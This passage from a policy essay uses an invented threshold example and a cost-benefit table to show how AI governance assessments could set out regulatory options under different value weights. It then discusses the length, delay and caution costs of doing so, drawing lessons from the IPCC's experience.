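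With better data, the writers could also show how the choice depends on the reader's values. In an invented example, developers release 100 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and examining each model costs $1 million. A high threshold covers 20 models, including six of the dangerous ones. A low threshold covers 50, including nine. A regulator who uses the high threshold but can also add models below it spends another $5 million on staff and adds five models, two of them dangerous.

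If a minister thinks that examining one dangerous model is worth *v*, an option that covers *n* of them at a cost of *c* has a net value of

v × n − c.

| Option | Yearly cost (*c*) | Dangerous models covered (*n*) | Best option if *v* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 0 | below $3.3 million |
| High threshold | $20 million | 6 | $3.3–5 million |
| High threshold, and the regulator can add models | $30 million | 8 | $5–20 million |
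| Low threshold | $50 million | 9 | above $20 million |

Each option is best for some readers. The table gives results under every weight, which is more useful than a ranking under one. The minister only has to decide what *v* is. If she chooses the high threshold alone, her opponents can ask why she values examining a dangerous model at less than $5 million. Douglas makes a similar point about climate policy. She would rather hear a politician say that the evidence is too weak to outweigh cheap energy than deny the evidence, because the first response lets others ask what evidence would change his mind.

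But varying the weights does not correct for missing options. Suppose the minister sets *v* at $15 million, and the writers leave out the regulator's power to add models. The low threshold looks best, with a net value of $85 million against $70 million for the high one. If the writers restore the missing option and change nothing else, it ranks first at $90 million.

The table also depends on which models the writers count as dangerous. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves some trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and classifying a borderline model probably involves one. A table like this would also give a false impression of precision because AI researchers don't yet have comparable figures for most mitigations, but writers can already produce the entry in words.

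### What the safeguards would cost

The prose entry is about 180 words long. Eight such entries would take about three pages, which would easily fit in the safety report's fifty-page chapter. Entries for 40 of the governance instruments the UN panel counted would take about 14 pages, far more than the panel's governance chapter has. The panel could put them in an appendix, but fewer officials would read them there.

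Delay is a more serious problem. Edenhofer and Kowarsch call map-making "an immense and time-consuming effort", but the UN panel's members wrote their first report in about a month and a half. If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, it falls by about 42% in six months, so an entry on thresholds could be out of date before reviewers finish reviewing it. Assessors could reduce this problem by publishing the options separately and revising them one at a time. Nelson said the safety report's team already issues updates between editions.

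The safeguards could also make the text bland. Reviewers who disagree may each object to a different sentence until only the obvious ones remain. At the summit, Bengio said that scientists should officially claim only what they are "totally sure about". Nobody can be totally sure what an untried law would do, so a strict version of this rule would let writers say almost nothing about such a law's consequences. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that scientists who hedge to avoid value judgments can end up leaving to others a judgment they ought to offer themselves.

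Mahony describes how the IPCC showed this kind of caution in its fourth assessment, which left out some extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were highly uncertain. Critics replied that coastal officials would want to know about a possible seven-metre rise, however unlikely. Recording dissent could have helped here by letting the experts who took the extreme projections seriously explain why, without needing everyone else to agree.

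Nobody seems to have tested these safeguards together, or compared an assessment that has them with one that doesn't. Some bodies have used parts of them. For example, NTIA's comparison of policies on open-weight models included the option of leaving the models alone.

The map-maker model has been tried for longer. Edenhofer and Kowarsch write that it guided the IPCC's work on mitigation "to some extent". A 2011 report compared rival views of bioenergy, and the 2014 report explored what different climate goals would involve and included a chapter on ethics. But governments cut material from the 2014 summary, and Edenhofer told the Potsdam Institute that "this enlightened approach came under attack in Berlin". He and Kowarsch later acknowledged that many governments presumably don't want critical evaluations of their own policies. *Urgent need to move toward solution orientated environmental*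 (2022) argued that the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity still lacked the capacity for this kind of work.

Governments can't cut text from either AI assessment, so Bengio's options step might have a better chance of staying in. The UN panel's thematic briefs would be an easy place to try it, since members could add a single entry and then ask officials what they had learned from it.
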